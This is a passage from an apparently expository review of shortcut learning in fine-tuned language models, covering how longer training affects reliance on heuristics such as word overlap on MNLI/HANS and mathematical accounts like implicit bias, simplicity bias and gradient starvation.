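| QNLI, 1,000 examples | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| RTE, full | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| MRPC, full | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| CoLA, full | 63.0 | 62.4 |

Longer training helped most on the MNLI sample and not at all on the full MRPC and CoLA datasets. Tu and colleagues cite this work as similar to their own finding, but the two experiments cover very different stages of learning. Three epochs on 1,000 examples take only 96 steps. Zhang and colleagues' longest run had 3,200 steps, which is 100 epochs on the small sample but only about a quarter of an epoch on all of MNLI. That run therefore ends well before the BERT curve on full MNLI begins.

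Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, trained the larger BERT for 20 epochs on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and compared 25 runs of their method with 25 runs of the standard three-epoch recipe. Average accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%, and results varied much less between seeds on all three datasets. Their method also restored a correction to the training algorithm that the standard recipe omits, so the extra epochs don't account for the whole improvement. Zhang and colleagues used the correction in both conditions, so their comparison is a cleaner test of training length.

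Mosbach and colleagues also looked for overfitting and found that, on RTE, development accuracy did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001. This suggests that extra epochs may not damage ordinary accuracy, but neither paper includes a challenge set. A model could reach a very low training loss while still relying on an artifact that appears in both the training and development data.

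A small sample also contains few counterexamples. If MNLI has 727 counterexamples with complete overlap, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about two, and training for 100 epochs will just repeat those two 100 times. In the few-example experiments by Utama and colleagues, additional epochs on the same sample did not restore the accuracy on HANS counterexamples that RoBERTa had lost at the start. Extra training on a small dataset can therefore greatly improve a model's ordinary accuracy without reducing its reliance on heuristics.

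### Ten epochs on video questions

In their video experiments, Shin and colleagues examine the same question in larger models trained with LoRA. The 7-billion-parameter model they tracked could already answer many questions without the video after one epoch, and it kept this ability through all ten.

Stopping partway through the first epoch probably wouldn't have prevented this shortcut either. Accuracy without the video was already far above chance with only 1,000 training questions, and ten epochs on that many questions amount to less than a fifth of one epoch on the full set.

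Under Tu and colleagues' explanation, accuracy would not recover with more epochs if the training questions contained few exceptions to the pattern. But Shin and colleagues didn't identify the pattern, so nobody can count the exceptions. They did rule out the position of the correct option as the pattern. When they reshuffled the options every epoch, fine-tuning still raised accuracy without the video by 30.2 points, compared with 30.5 points in ordinary training.

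The shortcut wasn't necessary for good performance on the original task. Shin and colleagues' method blocks weight changes, at every training step, along directions the model uses to process text. The model then scored 89.2% with the video, compared with 89.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy without the video rose by only 6.0 points. In this case, restricting what the model could learn at each step limited the shortcut, which changing the number of epochs had not done.

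A model can pick up an artifact in its first epoch and still learn something useful that carries over to new data. Despite the shortcut, the ordinarily fine-tuned model gained 11.8 points over the original model on AoTBench and 7.6 on Vinoground, two tests of whether a model understands the order of events. It gained about two points on two further tests and lost 1.5 on another.

### When to stop training

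For BERT on MNLI, a typical early-stopping rule would end training before BERT has finished improving on HANS. If MNLI accuracy levels off at epoch 3 and the rule waits three epochs for an improvement, training ends around epoch 6. A rule based on development loss could stop training even earlier, because Tu and colleagues found that this loss increased while accuracy stayed almost the same. Dhayalkar's untested suggestion to stop near epoch 3, when word attributions stabilize, would also have cut off most of the improvement on HANS.

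Running all 20 epochs and then picking the checkpoint with the best development accuracy is also an unreliable way to find a model that does well on counterexamples. MT-DNN's second epoch beat its third by 0.10 points on MNLI, or about ten of the 9,815 development pairs. The second epoch also scored higher on HANS, but such a small difference on MNLI could easily have favored the third. For BERT, the checkpoint with the highest MNLI accuracy might come from epoch 4 or epoch 14, with very different results on counterexamples.

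An experimenter can do better without building a new test set, but only for a heuristic they already suspect. MNLI's development set has too few non-entailments with complete overlap to be useful, but it would have about 630 above the overlap cutoff from the 6.4% removal. Accuracy on 630 examples has a standard error of about two points, so a change of ten points between checkpoints would be easy to see.

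The value of extra epochs depends first on whether the training data contain counterexamples to the heuristic. Du and colleagues planted a quotation mark with no counterexamples, and DistilBERT still followed it every time after six epochs. MNLI has counterexamples to its negation heuristic in nearly every batch, so a model can learn from many of them in the first epoch and may gain little from a tenth. Longer training can help most when counterexamples are rare but numerous enough for the model to learn a pattern that applies to new sentences. The 727 overlap counterexamples in MNLI seem to be enough for BERT to improve on rearranged words, while the 247 in QQP did little to improve accuracy on the longer, more complex questions in PAWS.

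The evidence that longer fine-tuning lowers accuracy on counterexamples is weaker. Only the MT-DNN experiment shows a drop as ordinary training continues past peak in-distribution accuracy, and it is a single run with three measurements. A model that has already learned useful grammar from other tasks may lose more accuracy from extra epochs on MNLI than BERT does, but testing that would require several MT-DNN runs of ten epochs or more.

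## Mathematical accounts of why simple cues come first

A model with only two weights can learn a cue first, get every counterexample wrong and then slowly recover, much as BERT did with the planted digit. We can work through such a model's training by hand to see why it learns the cue first and what determines the length of the delay. Theorems about small neural networks suggest that some of the same causes apply to models that can learn more complicated functions.

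### Logistic regression with two features

Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. One is a cue of size 1 that agrees with the label in 90% of examples, the same rate as the strongest planted digit. The other is a core feature of size 0.2 that represents the intended reasoning and always agrees with the label. Size represents how easy a feature is to use, since a smaller feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

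The model multiplies the cue by a weight *u* and the core feature by a weight *v*, adds the two results to get a score, and predicts the label with the same sign as the score. Multiplying the score by the correct label gives the margin *m*, which is positive when the model is right:

*m* = *u* + 0.2*v* for a heuristic-consistent example

*m* = −*u* + 0.2*v* for a counterexample

The model gives the correct label a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*m*), and the loss is −log *p*, as in BERT's fine-tuning.

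Each example pushes the weights toward a larger margin for itself, with a force proportional to 1 − *p*. Both weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for every example. With a learning rate of 1, the average first update is:

cue weight: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

core weight: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The core feature's small size reduces both the update to its weight and the effect of that weight on the score. The cue now moves the score by 0.4, twenty times as much as the core feature, which moves it by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Counterexamples therefore have a margin of −0.38, and the model misclassifies all of them.

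The table continues the calculation, with all the data in every update.

| Updates | Cue's effect on score | Core feature's effect | *p*, heuristic-consistent | *p*, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 60% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 85% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 92% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 98% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 5.4 | over 99% | 99% |

The recovery happens because examples the model has already fit contribute little to the gradient. After 100 updates, 1 − *p* is about 0.08 for a heuristic-consistent example and 0.74 for a counterexample, so each counterexample contributes about nine times as much. There are nine times as many heuristic-consistent examples, so the two groups' effects on the cue weight nearly cancel. Both groups still increase the core weight. After about 250 updates, the core feature has more influence than the cue, and the model begins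 to get the counterexamples right.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on this loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. That solution is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here, that requires *u* + 0.2*v* ≥ 1 and −*u* + 0.2*v* ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives *v* ≥ 5, so the solution is (0, 5), which gives the cue zero weight.

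Training approaches this limit very slowly. For almost every dataset, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of updates, while the loss shrinks as 1/*t*. In the two-feature example, the cue weight levels off at ln 3, or about 1.1, rather than returning to zero, and the cue loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing. After a million updates, the cue still supplies about a tenth of the score on heuristic-consistent examples.

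Without counterexamples, only the condition *u* + 0.2*v* ≥ 1 remains, and the maximum-margin solution is about (0.96, 0.19). The cue has 25 times as much influence as the core feature. If the weights start at zero, every update points in exactly this direction, so longer training makes the model more confident without changing which feature it relies on. It would still misclassify any example whose cue points to the wrong label.

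### Comparison with the fine-tuning experiments

Both versions of the calculation have a counterpart in the planted-cue experiments. BERT's accuracy on examples with wrong digits collapsed and then partly recovered, while the accuracy of DistilBERT, which saw no counterexamples to its quotation mark, did not recover. After one update, the two-weight model follows the cue on every example but gives its chosen label a probability of only about 60%. The BERT that Utama and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples similarly followed the digit almost every time but with low confidence.

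The calculation also shows that the core feature can take longer to learn when counterexamples are rare. If they make up 1% of examples instead of 10%, the core feature needs about 4,000 updates to overtake the cue instead of 250. This fits the results of Tu and colleagues, who saw lower HANS scores after removing high-overlap non-entailments, and of Lai and colleagues, who saw lower scores on challenging questions as the share of shortcut questions rose.

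These update counts can't be converted into BERT training steps because they depend on the learning rate and the invented feature sizes. The model also has a perfect core feature and no wrong labels, whereas some MNLI labels are debatable. Its learning rate is constant, whereas most BERT runs reduce theirs to zero within a few epochs. The slow approach to the limit is therefore weak evidence about a three-epoch run, although the earlier stage, in which the core feature overtakes the cue, could happen in that time.

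The training algorithm also differs, since BERT fine-tuning normally uses a version of Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam can lead to a different limit. In the two-feature example, Adam's first update would change both weights by about the same amount, so the cue would have five times as much influence as the core feature instead of twenty times. The model would still get every counterexample wrong at first.

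Later proofs relax some of the other assumptions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends it to large learning rates. But a deep linear network still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so neither result covers a model that can build new features during training.

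### Simple functions in neural networks

A network with nonlinear layers could in principle learn simple and complicated patterns at the same time. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether it does. They trained networks on two-way classification tasks, mostly with images, and measured how much of each network's success a linear classifier could explain. Their measure is

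μ = *I*(*F*; *Y*) − *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*)

Here *I*(*F*; *Y*) is the information that the network's predictions *F* give about the labels *Y*. The second term is the information *F* still gives about *Y* once we know the linear classifier's predictions *L*. It is zero if the network has learned nothing beyond the linear classifier.

In the initial epochs, a linear classifier explained almost all of the networks' improvement. One task divided ten kinds of image into two groups of five. When the network matched the best linear classifier on this task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier with the same amount of information about the labels would have accounted for 31%. The networks then learned more complicated patterns but kept what they had learned in the linear stage, even when training continued until they fit every training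 example.

Nakkiran and colleagues see this as a reason networks generalize well, since the early linear classifier also works on new data. If the early classifier relied on an artifact, the same tendency would preserve the heuristic. Their evidence for the order of learning comes from experiments on networks with random starting weights. Their theorem covers only the retention of the early classifier, in a simplified setting.

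Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result about which feature a network uses. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Their theorem covers data with two features that each predict the label perfectly, while all the remaining inputs are noise. One feature needs a single cut, and the other, called a 3-slab, needs two because one class lies between two regions of the other class.

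After a constant number of updates, the network relies almost entirely on the single-cut feature, and the weights on the 3-slab feature have barely moved from their random starting values. The two features take values of similar size, so the difference in learning comes from their shape. The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer, where only that layer's input weights are trained. Training uses the hinge loss, which gives no gradient for examples the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Since the simple feature has no counterexamples, this setting corresponds to the two-feature model that never recovers.

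Shah and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the simple feature predicts only 95% of labels and each of several complicated features predicts 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. Without the simple feature in the data, networks of the same size learned the complicated ones and scored 100%.

In this experiment, accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, higher than the simple feature alone could achieve. Since scrambling the complicated features didn't affect test accuracy, the networks had probably memorized many of the exceptions individually. A network can therefore fit the exceptions late in training without learning the intended feature. The two-weight model can't represent this outcome because it has no weights for memorizing individual examples.

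It is less clear how to apply this theory to sentences. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. When a feature is a number, it is easy to count the cuts needed to separate two classes, but no similar count is available for a feature like "the premise's subject is the hypothesis's object."

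### Gradient starvation

Lai and colleagues guessed that once a heuristic answers most of the training questions, the rest may not be enough to make a model learn anything better. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named a closely related effect "gradient starvation". In the paper's simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network uses the common feature to fit the examples that contain both, so those examples soon provide little gradient for learning the rarer one.

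*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes. The network can then classify every point by its horizontal coordinate, and it ignores the vertical one. Training longer, using dropout and switching to the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. The shift removed the points that horizontal position couldn't classify, so the two arrangements differ much as the digit, which had counterexamples, differs from the quotation mark, which had none.

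The paper's formal definition concerns the finished network. Let *z*₂ be how strongly the trained network responds to feature 2, and let *s*₁ be the strength of feature 1, which depends on both its size and how widely the examples share it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0

so that making feature 1 stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature 2. The theorem proves this inequality when feature 1 is the stronger of two features that are slightly mixed together in the examples.

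The proof applies to a two-class task and uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It also assumes a network so wide that its internal features stay almost fixed during training, which makes the output approximately linear in the weights.

The two-feature model shows the same effect when the cue has no counterexamples. Doubling the cue's size cuts the core weight in the maximum-margin solution from 0.19 to 0.05. With counterexamples, the solution is (0, 5) whatever the cue's size, so a stronger cue can delay learning of the core feature but doesn't reduce the weight it reaches in the limit.

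The theorem supports the idea behind Lai and colleagues' guess, but it compares final responses, so it doesn't establish when the network learns each feature. It also gives no threshold for how many challenging questions are too few. The paper's proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. This discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, and in the simplified theory it makes the network learn each feature independently of the others.

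### A proof with counterexamples and learned features

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, address the timing directly for a network whose features change during training. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two values, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither value alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is a cue that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining values are noise.

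The network has two layers and trains both at once with the logistic loss, using fresh examples in every batch. Its starting weights are very small. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into these phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as its weight in the output.
- The cue weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the cue gets a much larger initial push, by a factor of roughly √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the cue almost entirely.
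- For most of the run, the cue grows more slowly because the network already classifies the heuristic-consistent examples by a wide margin. Those examples now supply so little gradient that the XOR weights hardly grow.

According to the theorem, after as many updates as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on heuristic-consistent examples and 0% on counterexamples as *d* grows. Besides being learned first, a strong cue therefore keeps the network from learning the XOR rule in the usual number of updates.

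This full result requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of counterexamples must approach zero as the inputs get longer. In the digit experiment, the corresponding share was fixed between 10% and 40%. The proof that the cue grows exponentially at the start also covers a fixed share, but the proof that XOR stays suppressed does not.

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for the case where the share of counterexamples is fixed. When the share was large enough in the simulations, the cue weights grew and then shrank, and several hidden units learned XOR around step 500. Some units specialized in XOR and others in the cue, so the cue did not disappear. Similarly, at the end of the digit experiment, BERT classified most wrong-digit examples correctly but still did better with the right digit.

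The simplified calculation follows one hidden unit and estimates when XOR overtakes the cue:

τ = ln(√γ / *w*₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Here *w*₀ is the strength of the XOR feature when the cue reaches its plateau, and τ is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If *w*₀ is 0.001, τ is about 18 when 10% of examples are counterexamples, 84 when 1% are, and 570 when 0.1% are. Rarer counterexamples again mean a much longer delay, although these numbers apply to an idealized unit, not a whole network.

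Earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) also found that stronger or simpler cues slow the learning of the core feature, and that networks retain the cue after they learn the core feature. But networks don't always learn the two in separate phases. "The cue comes first" may therefore mean only that a network learns the cue faster at the start, not that it finishes learning the cue before it begins learning the core feature.

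*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) instead treats each training example as a player that can push either a part of the network that detects the cue or a part that detects the core feature. A push has a higher payoff when it agrees with the average update and reduces the loss more. In this model, updates computed from the whole dataset favor the cue, while the randomness of small batches favors the core feature.

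The game model assumes that the two parts already exist and don't interact, that each example has exactly one cue and one core feature, and that training uses squared error. It is therefore better suited to studying which part wins than how the parts form. BERT learned the overlap heuristic despite training in small batches, so batch randomness alone doesn't prevent the problem.

### Cues that are harder than the task

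In all of these accounts, the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature. Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, argue that a cue becomes a shortcut only when this is true. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the earliest layer after which the predicted label for an example no longer changes. The prediction at each layer is based on the labels of the training examples with the most similar representations at that layer.

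They then stacked pairs of pictures, with a cue on top and the core feature below. The two always agreed in training. Afterward, they blanked out the cue and tested a ResNet18 network on the bottom picture alone.

| Cue (average depth) | Core feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photograph (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
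| White patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.78% |

When the cue was harder than the core feature, the network did not use it, even though it perfectly predicted the label. When the cue was easier, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing in one case and to 68.78% in another. The second figure varied by about 20 points between runs, so an easier cue doesn't always replace the core feature completely.

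The two-feature model gives the same rule when the cue has no counterexamples. The maximum-margin weights are proportional to the features' sizes, so the model correctly classifies an example whose cue points to the wrong label only if the core feature is larger than the cue.

Every cue agreed with the label throughout training, so the pictures can't show how an easy but unreliable cue compares with a harder, reliable one. Murali and colleagues stress that a cue's difficulty depends on the model. A cue that is always in the same position can be a shortcut for a network that uses position, but a network that treats its input as an unordered set may not be able to use it. Pretraining changes the model, so it can change which features are easy.

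### What pretraining changes

Most of the results above are for networks that start from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from a model that can already detect many features of language. We can represent this in the two-feature model by making the core feature larger. With 10% counterexamples, raising its size from 0.2 to 0.6 lets it overtake the cue after 23 updates instead of about 250. At size 1, it has more influence than the cue after the first update, and the model never goes through a stage of getting counterexamples wrong. A model therefore need not be late to learn a feature that pretraining has made easy to extract.

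For the same reason, a heuristic that looks complicated in terms of words may be simple for BERT. A linear classifier that receives only word counts can learn that *not* goes with contradiction, but it can't check whether the premise and the hypothesis contain the same words, because that requires combining information from both sentences, as XOR combines two values. Yet BERT may learn to use overlap sooner, if Shinoda and colleagues are right that pretraining already lets it detect overlap. Predictions about which heuristic comes first should therefore be based on the pretrained representations rather than on how complex the rule is when a person writes it out.

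RoBERTa learned the overlap heuristic even though grammar was extractable. It did better than chance on HANS before fine-tuning, but lost most of that advantage after training on small MNLI samples. In the two-feature model, a cue of size 1 permanently outweighs a core feature of size 0.6 if there are no counterexamples. Grammar may have been usable but harder to use than overlap, and the samples contained very few examples where the two disagreed.

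The comparison is limited because the two-feature model can change only the weights on its features, whereas fine-tuning also changes the layers that produce BERT's and RoBERTa's features. A feature can therefore become easier or harder to extract during the run. When Utama and colleagues penalized RoBERTa for moving far from its pretrained weights, it kept most of its original advantage on HANS. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had changed the features, or at least how later layers used them. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by measuring, at each checkpoint, how easily a simple classifier can extract overlap and sentence structure and how accurate the model is on counterexamples.
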